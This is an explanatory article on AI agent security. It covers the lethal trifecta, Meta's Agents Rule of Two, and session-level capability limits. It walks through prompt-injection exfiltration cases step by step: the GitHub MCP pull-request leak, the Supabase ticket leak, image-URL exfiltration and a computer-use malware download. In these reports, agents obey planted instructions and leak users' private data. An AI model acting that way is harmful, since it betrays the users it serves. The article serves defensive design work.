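# The Lethal Trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two: Limiting What an AI Agent Can Combine

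## Prompt injection and the origins of the two rules

The lethal trifecta is a combination of three capabilities in one AI agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the private data. Later that year, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a similar list into a design rule that an agent working without supervision may have at most two of three risky properties at a time. Both rules are based on the premise that nobody can yet guarantee that a language model will ignore an instruction hidden in something it reads.

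### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model sends it a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, such as running a command or fetching a web page. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, which may come after hundreds of tool calls.

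A model's context window is the text it receives at each step. (Engineers also use the term for the maximum length of that text.) This text mostly grows. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the old one, unchanged, so a web page that the agent fetched at step three is still there at step forty. When the text nears the limit, the program replaces it with a condensed version derived from everything before it. A session is one run of an agent with one continuous context window, and a new session starts with a fresh one.

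The developer's instructions, the user's request and an email from a stranger all reach the model in a single sequence of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. To keep them apart, developers wrap each piece in tags that give it a role, such as "user" or "tool". According to Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the system's text should take priority over the user's, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, never as commands.

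Models do not reliably go by the tags, and the style of a text can outweigh its label. Ye and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only from the tags. Then they ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening that included some of the model's own reasoning. With the correct tags, the probes gave that reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. With all the tags removed, the probability was 83%. When they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, it was 85% again, and the probes gave the same text only a 2% probability of being the user's.

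The same measurement predicts which attacks work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that about 2% succeeded where the probes showed the least confusion about roles and 70% where they showed the most. In a separate test, an agent had to summarize a web page containing a fake command from the user. The plain attack succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. When the researchers added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%. They take this as a sign that the models had memorized common attacks and had not learned to track where text comes from. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well resist this trick, but the result still shows that a model can block nearly all familiar attacks and fail against an unfamiliar one.

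### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. Riley Goodside posted early examples in which GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage, obeyed a command inside the passage instead, even when the prompt warned that the passage might contain tricks. In September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the weakness and pointed out that companies were already building products on GPT-3. Their software combined a fixed instruction with whatever the user typed and sent the result to the model as one string.

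Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a website builds a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. The standard fix is the parameterized query, which sends the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models. By April 2023, he had added a note to the same post conceding that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

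In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, criticized the analogy as too comforting in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training a model to favor instructions over data, or marking which parts are data, can make attacks harder, but neither gives the model a built-in distinction between the two. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that designers should focus on limiting what the system can do once an attack gets through.

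An injected agent is a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its own authority on another's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* took the term from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file, so the compiler overwrote the records. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy's remedy was to have the compiler present a specific permission for each file it wrote, supplied by whoever wanted the file written. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no remedy of this kind.

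People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its own safety rules, for example to get a recipe for napalm. In prompt injection, the user is typically the victim, and the attacker is someone else who wrote a web page or an email. Willison's test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether trusted and untrusted text have been joined. He points out that developers who think the term means jailbreaking tend to ignore it, since an embarrassing answer from a chatbot looks like the model maker's problem and not theirs. Ye and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include jailbreaks in which the user's message imitates a more privileged role.

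### The Model Context Protocol

An agent needs tools to do harm, and tools have become much easier to add since late 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced MCP, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and software. Before that, developers had to write a separate connector for every data source. Under MCP, whoever runs a service can publish an MCP server, a program that offers a set of tools, and any agent that supports the protocol can use it. Anthropic released ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems at launch. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year.

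A user can therefore give one agent a mail server from one maker, a code-hosting server from another and a web-browsing server from a third. Each maker can check its own tools, but none of them knows what else the user has installed. The agent's developer may not control these tools either. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the sandbox that restricts shell commands does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. A server can also change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, objects that letting end users combine tools this way leaves critical security decisions to them, because they would have to understand the trifecta and avoid assembling it by accident.

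### From Chromium to the Agents Rule of Two

The idea of forbidding a combination is older than AI agents. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has had a "Rule Of 2" in its security documentation since 2019, a date given by Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a piece of code may have no more than two of the following:

- untrustworthy inputs, meaning data from a source that nobody has verified, or in a format too complex to parse with confidence;
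- an unsafe implementation language, such as C or C++, in which a programming mistake can corrupt the computer's memory;
- high privilege, such as the power to do anything that the person at the keyboard could do.

The rule is based on past bugs. A bug in privileged code that handles untrustworthy input usually creates a vulnerability of high or critical severity. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of 130 public critical bugs in Chromium were obviously due to memory corruption. The security team therefore generally refuses new features that have all three properties. Developers can instead rewrite the code in a safe language, run it in a sandbox with few privileges, or accept input only from a source that can prove its identity cryptographically.

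The rule has exceptions and old violations. Chrome's networking code is a large C++ program that parses data from anyone on the internet, and on Windows it does not run in a sandbox by default. The Chromium project calls this combination "the doom zone" and says the rule has kept developers from shipping some features.

Willison came to the trifecta differently, after years of collecting reports of chatbots that leaked data. Willison described the pattern in a post about GitLab's chatbot on 23 May 2025 and named it three days later, in a post about GitHub's official MCP server. Researchers had shown that an agent using this server could read an issue filed by a stranger, look into the user's private repositories and publish what it found, all with tools from a single maker. The full post on the trifecta followed on 16 June. In August, Alex Russell pointed out how much the idea resembled Chromium's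 rule, and Willison published a link to the rule.

On 31 October 2025, Meta published the Agents Rule of Two and credited both predecessors. Its three properties are processing untrustworthy inputs (A), having access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and changing state or communicating externally (C). The rule differs most from the trifecta in C, which covers harmful actions as well as leaks. Willison (2025) welcomed this addition in *Prompt injection* because the trifecta covers only data theft.

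### How far the analogy holds

The agent rules follow Chromium's in forbidding a combination instead of trying to perfect each part. Browsers and agents routinely read strangers' text and handle private files. A designer can follow such a rule before anyone writes the code, by looking at what the system can do and choosing what to remove. This does not require foreseeing a particular attack or estimating how often a filter will miss one.

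The analogy is weaker for Chromium's second property, the use of an unsafe language. A safe programming language removes a whole class of bugs. When the project replaced its C++ parser for JSON, a common data format, with one written in Rust, the new parser could handle untrustworthy data at high privilege without breaking the rule. In an agent, the language model corresponds to the unsafe language, and there is no safe model to switch to. Meta therefore presents its rule as a stopgap until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

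Applied literally, Chromium's rule would be very strict with agents. One of the three properties is always present, so an agent could read untrusted content or hold high privilege, but not both. David C recommends a principle about as strict, which comes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, a model that processes someone's text keeps only the privileges that person would have. The agent rules are looser. They divide privilege into seeing sensitive things and acting on the outside world, and they let an agent that reads untrusted content keep one of these. This carries some risk. Meta's diagram at first marked each pair of properties as "safe", and Willison objected that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without private data. The label now reads "lower risk".

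Chromium's developers also have a way of cleaning dangerous input. They can decode an image in a complicated format inside a sandbox and pass on only the raw pixels, which are simple enough for privileged code to handle. *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* rules out the equivalent for language models, in which one model summarizes a suspicious web page and only the summary goes to an agent with more power. Developers must assume that anyone who controls part of a model's input controls all of its output, so the summary is as untrustworthy as the page. The guidelines do accept output in a very restricted form, such as a list of numbers, but most of what people want from an agent is text.

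## How three capabilities combine into a data leak

In this kind of theft, an agent reads text that an attacker wrote, follows the instructions in it, obtains private data and sends the data somewhere the attacker can see. Willison gives the example of an email assistant. The attacker sends the user an email addressed to the assistant, asking it to forward any password-reset messages to an outside address and then delete them. The assistant reads the email during its normal work, searches the inbox, forwards the messages it finds and deletes them, using only abilities the user wanted it to have.

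The model affects only whether the agent obeys the attacker's instructions. Models behave differently from one run to the next, so an attack that fails once may work on a later attempt.

The private data can also enter the context window before the attacker's text. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a test that Google DeepMind designed for an email agent. The user mentions a passport or social security number, then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The agent doesn't need to fetch the number because it is already in the context window. An attack can work whenever the attacker's text and the private data are both in the window and the agent can still send something.

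The user may not notice the leak, because private data can leave through a tool call without appearing in the agent's answer. *Silent Egress* (2026) found this by recording agents' network traffic instead of only reading their answers. A safety test that inspects only the answers will miss such a leak.

### What counts as each capability

Willison points out that access to private data is one of the most common reasons to give an agent tools. Private data includes mail, files and company databases but also, less obviously, the earlier conversation, passwords stored in a project folder and anything visible in a browser where the user has logged in. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to copy an email address from the settings page of an account that was still logged in. Even a chatbot without tools can hold some private data. For example, the standing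 instructions for xAI's Grok began with the user's name, Twitter handle and location.

Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered. An inbox is both private data and untrusted content, because it holds personal messages and anyone can add to it. The same is true of a help desk, or a sales database with a form that the public can fill in. The user does not have to open the attacker's message. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant searched the user's mail to answer an ordinary question and retrieved the attacker's email, which the attacker had padded with sections on topics that employees were likely to ask about. An image can also carry an attacker's instructions. The security team at the browser maker Brave hid instructions in a screenshot, in text that people could not see.

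Outbound channels are the hardest to list. A web address can carry data after the site name, and the server that receives the request can record it. An attacker can therefore have the model include an image reference in its answer whose address contains the stolen data. When the chat application displays the answer, it requests the image and sends the data to the attacker's server, without the agent calling any tool. A clickable link works the same way, except that the user has to click it, so in an attack on Slack's AI assistant the link was disguised as a prompt to log in again. Some chat systems automatically fetch every posted link to show a preview, so nobody has to click.

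Other channels look like harmless features. The web search tool in Notion 3.0 accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so a search could send data to whoever ran the site. An agent can also leak data without contacting an outside server, by writing it in a comment, ticket or shared document that the attacker can read. To find every outbound channel, a designer has to check the agent's tools, what other software does with the agent's output, and who can read the places the agent writes to.

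### Why removing one capability is enough

The claim behind the trifecta is that this kind of theft requires all three capabilities. In logical notation, with P for private data, U for untrusted content and O for an outbound channel:

leak → P and U and O

A leak therefore requires all three capabilities. Without private data, the agent has nothing to leak; without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to give it instructions; and without an outbound channel, the data stays where it is. This is true however the model behaves. Even an agent that follows all of the attacker's instructions can't leak data if it has no way to send it out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same logic to models that have been trained to behave maliciously. A leak from such a model also requires several conditions at once, including access to a secret,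 a permitted way to send it out, and someone able to receive it, and removing any one of them prevents the leak.

An agent with all three capabilities can leak data, but it may never do so. A leak requires that the attacker's text reach the agent, that the model obey it, and that the data arrive somewhere the attacker can read it. Recent models obey much less often than older ones. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The testers ran 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an automatic reviewer checking its actions. None succeeded against the three newest models.

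This is a strong result, but it gives a different kind of assurance from removing a capability. If the 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and a real attacker can invent others, as Rehberger did in August 2026. According to Willison, in *19 posts tagged “johann-rehberger”*, Rehberger's attack tricked Claude Code into running malicious code with the same kind of reviewer switched on, and by his account it worked 80% of the time.

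The guarantee holds only if the capability is completely removed, and attackers have repeatedly found gaps in restrictions that were supposed to close the outbound channel. It also covers only thefts that rely on injected instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes leaks that need no attacker, which removing untrusted content would not prevent. For example, an agent loads passwords while debugging a program and later includes them in an email, or it remembers one user's budget and mentions it to another user.

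### The GitHub case: one server with all three capabilities

On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated the whole chain in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*. GitHub stores code in repositories, which may be public or private. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository and read its pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones containing personal information. They connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to the account through GitHub's official MCP server.

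The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker posted an issue on the public repository. It looked like a friendly suggestion about crediting the project's author, but it contained instructions for an agent.
2. The owner of the account asked the agent to look at the open issues, which is a routine request.
3. The agent fetched the issues, and the attacker's text entered its context window.
4. The agent followed the instructions and read the private repositories. It could do this because, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server works through the user's own account, and the access token for that account also opened the private repositories.
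5. The agent put what it had found into a pull request on the public repository.

Anyone could now read the names of the owner's private repositories, a plan to move to South America and the owner's salary. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop paying attention.

The server had no bug, and nobody had tampered with its tools. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was very new at the time and which the researchers considered well trained against misuse. The attacker had no right to read the private repositories but the agent did, just as the compiler had permission to overwrite the billing file when its user did not. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server.

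The company recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also published a rule for its own product, Guardrails, that allows one repository per session. The rule compares each tool call with earlier ones and blocks any call that names a different repository or owner. An agent that has read strangers' issues on the Pac-Man repository therefore can't open a private one, which keeps the attacker's text and the private data out of the same session. The rule applies only to GitHub's tools, so any private files the agent can read through another MCP server are still exposed.

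In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, and block them before they leaked. This protects what attackers probably want most, but it would be unlikely to stop a pull request that reveals someone's salary, because a salary does not look like the secrets being scanned for.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison wrote that he had worried about users combining several servers, with one reading private data, another bringing in malicious text and perhaps a third sending data out. GitHub's server did all three by itself. A few weeks later, researchers at Cato Networks reported the same problem in a server from Atlassian, which makes software for tracking tasks and support requests. An outsider could submit a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee's agent would read it and could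 then post internal data in a reply that the outsider could see. Willison recommended that the server post such replies only after a person confirms them.

### The Supabase case: a database write as the way out

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, July 2025) describes a similar attack found by General Analysis. Supabase provides databases for application developers, and its MCP server lets an agent query them. In this attack, a developer's database has one table of customer support messages and another of secret tokens for connecting to other services. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. The developer asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the attacker's ticket, looks up the secret tokens and adds them to the same ticket as a new message. The attacker then opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

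The agent's outbound channel is a write to the developer's own database. This leaks data because the support page shows that part of the database to the customer. Someone checking the agent for internet access would have missed this channel, because the agent sends no email and visits no website.

General Analysis had said that the agent bypassed row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each user may see. Supabase disputed this in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), saying that those rules stay in force, but conceded that the agent in the example was working with higher privileges. Either way, the agent could read the tokens. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

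The server's read-only mode closes this channel. According to Supabase's documentation, the mode runs every query as a database user without write permission and disables the other tools that make changes. The database itself therefore enforces the limit. This matters because Datadog Security Labs found that a different database server enforced read-only access only by wrapping each query in a read-only transaction, which the query could end. Supabase recommends read-only mode, but it has to be set in the server's address, so a developer who copies the plain address gets a server that can write.

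In read-only mode, the agent can still read the attacker's ticket, follow its instructions and look up the tokens, but it cannot write them back into the ticket. If Cursor has another way to send data out, such as a second MCP server or a tool that fetches web pages, the attacker can use that instead. Supabase therefore still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode. It also tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using classifiers to detect dangerous content, and reports that these reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its main advice is to keep agents away from real customer data.

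The same post shows how easy it is to misstate the rule. It restates the trifecta "in technical terms" as a model that understands instructions, the ability to call tools autonomously, and access to private data. This version leaves out untrusted content and the outbound channel. Nearly every useful agent fits it and would still fit it in read-only mode, even though that setting stops the attack in question.

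### What vendors fixed

Before the GitHub case, most reports concerned finished products, each from a single company. Willison's June 2025 post lists 14 he had seen affected between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack, Grok and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS. It adds three from the preceding weeks: Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's MCP server and GitLab's Duo chatbot. He writes that vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. His notes on the individual cases support his account of how vendors fixed the problems better than his claim that they fixed almost all of them promptly.

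| Product | When he reported it | Outbound channel | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | April 2023 | Images | Partial fix in December 2023 |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | June 2024 | Images | Blocked images from untrusted sites |
| Slack AI | August 2024 | Links | Called the behavior intended |
| Mistral Le Chat | October 2024 | Images | Restricted images |
| Claude for iOS | December 2024 | Images | Fixed |
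| GitLab Duo | May 2025 | Images | Limited images and links to trusted sites |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | Images and links | Fixed, about five months after the first report |

OpenAI was the slowest to close the image channel. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* records that Microsoft and Anthropic had already closed it in their chatbots while OpenAI was declining to do so. OpenAI's eventual fix checked whether each image was safe to load instead of blocking all outside images. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called this half-baked and noted that it did not yet cover the iPhone app. xAI closed Rehberger's reports about Grok as "informational", meaning it did not plan to treat them as vulnerabilities.

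Vendors had good reason to work on the outbound channel. Blocking images from unknown websites makes a chatbot only slightly less useful, while preventing it from reading the user's documents, or anything written by strangers, would defeat much of its purpose. Ordinary software can also do the blocking, and it follows its rules whatever the attacker tells the model.

The list is evidence that the weakness is common, but it does not show how much damage it has caused. Most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers who reported the flaws to the vendor. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way.

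### Why the rule addresses users

A company that builds a whole product can close the outbound channel for all its users, but users can undo that protection by adding their own tools. A chatbot maker may block every outside image, for example, but data can still leave through an email tool that a user connects later. Willison therefore directs his advice at the people who choose the tools. He thinks well of two technical approaches, a published set of design patterns for agents and Google DeepMind's CaMeL system, but both are for developers who control how an application works. Neither helps people who connect ready-made tools, so they can only avoid combining all three capabilities.

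In August 2025, Zenity Labs published an attack on developers who connect Jira, Atlassian's task tracker, to the AI code editor Cursor. Many companies automatically turn customers' support emails into Jira tickets. When a developer asked Cursor's agent to work on a ticket containing hidden instructions, at least some of the time the agent followed them, found a secret key in the code and sent it to a website. Cursor replied that this was a known issue and that users should install only MCP servers that access trusted content. To follow this advice, a developer would have to know that strangers had written some of the tickets in an internal system. Willison considers exposure to untrusted content difficult to remove, because attackers have so many ways of getting text in front of a model.

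The GitHub, Atlassian and Supabase cases also show that a single official server can provide all three capabilities, so users have to check what a server can do even if they don't combine it with other tools. Supabase's read-only mode removes a capability from its own server, and other makers could offer something similar. But no maker can promise that the capability will stay removed after the user adds another tool.

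### What the rule does not cover

The trifecta does not cover attacks that do damage without stealing anything. In October 2024, Rehberger carried out one that required no private data, against a demonstration version of Claude that operates a desktop computer. A web page contained instructions to download and launch a program, and Claude followed them. The program gave Rehberger remote control of the computer.

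Injected text can also corrupt an answer without any data leaving the system. Rehberger found that an attacker could make Grok give false answers only to users with a particular name, handle or location. Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting released in June 2026, restricts outbound requests, but OpenAI warns on its help page, which Willison quotes, that instructions hidden in a web page or an uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of a response.

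## What the Agents Rule of Two permits and forbids

Meta's rule covers attacks that do damage as well as attacks that steal data. Meta lists three properties that an agent can have:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs. These include anything that outsiders wrote, such as incoming email and web pages, because the text may contain a prompt injection.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data. Examples are users' data, company secrets, source code and the settings of production systems (the ones that a company's real services run on).
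- C: it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means creating, overwriting or deleting something, such as a file, a database record or a hotel booking.

An agent may have any two of these three properties in one session without supervision. Meta calls the permitted pairs AB, AC and BC. If a task needs all three in the same session, the agent must not work autonomously and requires at least some supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or from "another reliable means of validation".

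The limit applies to each session, so an agent can read strangers' emails in one session and pay invoices in another. The rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection. It does not cover the agent's own mistakes or milder results of an attack, such as a false statement in an answer.

### How the rule differs from the trifecta

Property A is the same as exposure to untrusted content. B covers private data, as in Willison's list, and adds sensitive systems. C covers outbound channels and adds changes of state. An agent with the trifecta therefore always has all three of Meta's properties. With P, U and O standing for the trifecta's three capabilities, as before:

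P and U and O → A and B and C

An agent can violate Meta's rule without having the trifecta. Suppose an agent reads email from outside a company and can delete records in the company's database, but can't send data out. It doesn't have the trifecta because it lacks an outbound channel, so an attacker can't use it to steal data. However, an attacker could email it instructions to delete the customer records. Under Meta's rule, this agent has all three properties because the outside email gives it A, access to the database gives it B, and permission to delete gives it C. To run it unsupervised, the company would have to restrict it to employees' email, move it to a test database, or remove its permission to delete.

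A short restatement of the rule can lose this difference. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026), a paper about running teams of agents on a small, formally verified operating-system kernel, describes B as access to private data and omits sensitive systems. If the agent in the example could delete records without reading them, it would satisfy Alhindi's version of the rule but break Meta's.

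The trifecta is a warning to people who combine tools, while Meta's rule gives developers three designs to compare, each of which limits convenience or ability in its own way. In a discussion on Hacker News, one participant asked Willison what the rule added to data-flow tracking, in which software labels each piece of data by its source and sensitivity and checks those labels before an action uses the data. Willison replied that the rule was a step forward "purely as a communication tool".

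### Three versions of Email-Bot

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarizes new email, searches old email and sends replies. Together, these abilities give it A, B and C, so a spam email can make it send private messages from the inbox to the attacker. Meta describes three ways to prevent this.

In the BC version, Email-Bot processes only email from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. Spam never enters the context window, so the assistant can search the inbox and send replies freely. The big problem, according to the website mbgsec's commentary on Meta's post, is that spam and private messages arrive in the same inbox and something has to tell them apart. Software would have to do this before the model reads anything, and checking the sender's name is not always enough, because a close friend may forward a stranger's message or lose control of an email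 account.

In the AC version, Email-Bot has no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta suggests running it in a test environment. The assistant may still obey an attacker's email, but there is nothing valuable for it to steal or damage. This version is useful to developers, but it can't manage anyone's real inbox because it has no access to private email.

In the AB version, Email-Bot reads everything, including spam, but it can send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft. An attacker's instructions may still lead the bot to gather private messages, but it can't send them to the attacker on its own. This version keeps most of what a user would want from the assistant. It can still send email, so Meta has restricted property C without removing it.

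### Properties that are restricted but not removed

The same is true of the other three agents that Meta describes, all of them hypothetical.

Meta classes the travel assistant as an AB agent. It searches the web for information about destinations and uses the customer's personal details to make bookings. Meta restricts C in two ways. A person must confirm every action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit, and the assistant can visit only web addresses that came from trusted sources, because an address it composed itself could carry private data. Booking a hotel still changes state, so the assistant has all three properties, and Meta can call it an AB agent only because it can't complete a booking alone.

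The research browser is an AC agent. It fills in forms and sends requests to any website, so Meta restricts B. The browser runs in a sandbox without the saved data that would keep the user logged in to other sites. Meta also limits the private information the agent can get beyond the user's initial request, and tells the user how the agent might share their data. But the request itself can be private. If someone asks the agent to compare treatments for an illness, a malicious page could trick it into revealing the illness to the page's owner.

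The internal coder is a BC agent. It writes and runs code across a company's infrastructure and can change some production systems. Its developers want few interruptions, so they restrict A (untrustworthy input) instead of having a person approve each step. A filter checks who wrote each piece of data and keeps untrustworthy sources out of the context window, and people review anything it has blocked by mistake.

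The mbgsec commentary doubts that such a filter would be easy to build, because programmers do not sign most of their commits (recorded changes to code). Without a cryptographic signature, the author's name on a commit is unverified. Even knowing who wrote a record may not be enough to decide whether to trust it. Willison counts anything an attacker might be able to add to as untrusted. A participant in the Hacker News discussion replied that this would include any customer database that had ever stored an email, although such a database might be the company's most trusted source of data.

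Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of the risks "deterministically", meaning that the protection does not depend on how the model behaves. This is true when ordinary software enforces a complete restriction, such as a fixed list of recipients who are all trustworthy. It is less true when the restriction depends on a person reading drafts carefully or a filter identifying authors correctly. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example because a user confirms a warning without reading it. A developer can therefore use the labels AB, AC and BC to see which property to examine, but not to judge how well the restriction works.

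### Switching pairs during a session

An agent may also move from one permitted pair to another without starting a new session. In Meta's example, the agent starts in AC, browsing the internet without access to anything private. It then switches to AB, gaining access to internal systems and permanently losing the ability to communicate. A still applies even though the agent has stopped visiting web pages, because the pages it read are still in its context window.

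Meta leaves readers to work out the other switches, advising them to make sure that no attack can complete the path from A through B to C. Whether a switch is safe depends on what remains after the agent loses a property. The program around the model can withdraw permission for C, and any later attempt to send or change something will fail. Withdrawing permission for A or B does not remove the text that the agent has already brought into its context window by using them.

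*Twin Agent* (2026), which proposes a way of splitting one agent into two with different privileges, gives a formula for how an undefended agent chooses its next action:

action = π(T, U, I)

T is the trusted text in the agent's context, U is the untrusted text, I is the session history (including the agent's own reasoning), and π is the process that turns these into an action. Removing the agent's browser leaves U unchanged, so an instruction in U can still influence every later action.

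A developer can use this to check any switch. Let a be 1 once untrusted content has entered the context window, and 0 before that. Let b be 1 once private data has entered it, or whenever the agent has access to a sensitive system. Let c be 1 whenever the agent can change state or communicate. Meta's rule then requires, at every step of an unsupervised session:

a × b × c = 0

Within a session, a can go from 0 to 1 but never back, and so can b if the agent has read private data. Only c can always return to 0. Once the agent has read both untrusted content and private data, c must therefore stay at 0 until the session ends. This gives the following results for the six possible switches:

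| Switch | What the context window already contains | Allowed in the same session? |
|---|---|---|
| AC to AB | Untrusted content | Yes, if C stays off |
| BC to AB | Private data | Yes, if C stays off |
| AC to BC | Untrusted content | No |
| BC to AC | Private data | No |
| AB to AC | Untrusted content and private data | No |
| AB to BC | Untrusted content and private data | No |

Both permitted switches drop C and end in AB, and neither can be reversed. For example, an agent switching from BC to AB could update a company's records, lose its ability to write or send anything, and then read support emails from strangers. It could not then browse the web freely, because web requests also send data out.

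Switching from AC to BC is dangerous because untrusted text the agent has already read stays in its context window. Suppose a coding agent reads a stranger's bug report, then loses its access to outside text and gains access to production systems. If the bug report contained instructions to delete something, the agent can now follow them.

Dropping B can fail in the same way. An agent might read employees' salaries, lose access to the personnel system and then go online to compare them with pay at other companies. A malicious page could tell it to enter the salaries in a form. Anyone who took Meta's path from A to B to C as a fixed order in time would miss this attack, because the private data comes before the untrusted content.

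The table assumes that the agent has used its permissions. If the agent had access to private files but never opened one, its context window contains no data from them, and it could safely move from BC to AC once that access is withdrawn. Allowing this move requires software that records what has entered the context window as well as what the agent was allowed to read.

### What it takes to turn off C

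Meta's example mentions only disabling communication, but C also includes changing state. If an agent has read a malicious web page and then gains permission to edit internal systems, it can damage them without sending anything out. The switch therefore has to block changes as well as messages to comply with Meta's rule. The agent can then read internal data and report to its user. The program that displays the report must not load images from addresses the agent wrote, since that would reopen an outbound channel.

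The block also has to cover any programs the agent has started. While an agent still has C, an attacker's instructions could make it launch a background program that waits for private files to appear and sends them out. Removing the agent's own email and web tools would not stop that program. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that can catch such programs because it works in the operating system. It labels data by its source, and the labels spread when one process starts another or when a process reads or writes a file. If a process carrying a forbidden label tries to connect to an outside server, the system blocks the connection. The system can add labels during a session but never removes them, for the same reason that a and b do not return to 0 after an agent has read something.

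*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on the security of coding agents, tests a simpler lock with a single yes-or-no flag. The flag turns on when the agent reads a sensitive file or any untrusted input, such as a GitHub issue or a crash log from outside. From then on, the lock stops the agent from writing files, unpacking archives, running commands or making web requests.

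This lock turns off C as soon as the agent has read either kind of material, while Meta's rule would let the agent keep C until both A and B applied. The extra caution makes the agent less useful to a programmer, because once it has read a bug report, it can't edit the code to fix the bug. It can't even run the project's tests, since that requires running commands.

### What can cross into a fresh session

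A switch that the table rules out requires a new session, which helps only if it contains none of the old session's text. An attacker's instruction can survive in a condensed context window, such as those Codex produces, or in a summary passed from one session to the next.

A short answer from a fixed list is safer. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports without reading the web pages they appear on. A separate program fetches the page and gives it to a fresh agent, which has no access to the project's files or the network, to check whether the page reports a regression (something that used to work but no longer does) in a certain part of the software. The program converts the reply into one of three preset words, and only that word reaches the agent that sorts the reports.

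A choice among three words carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, so the page has very little influence over the sorting agent. This assumes that nothing else gets through, such as information in how long the call takes or whether it fails. An attacker may still cause the wrong word to come back, and the arrangement is useless if the sorting agent opens the page itself.

An agent that starts a new session also loses what it has learned about the task. Meta (2026), in a post about agents that work on its own infrastructure, describes a session as a long-running conversation that can include many tasks and last for days. The longer a session runs, the more likely it is to contain both untrusted content and private data. Once it contains both, an agent that follows the rule would have to work without C, accept supervision or start a new session.

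### The dispute over "safe" pairs

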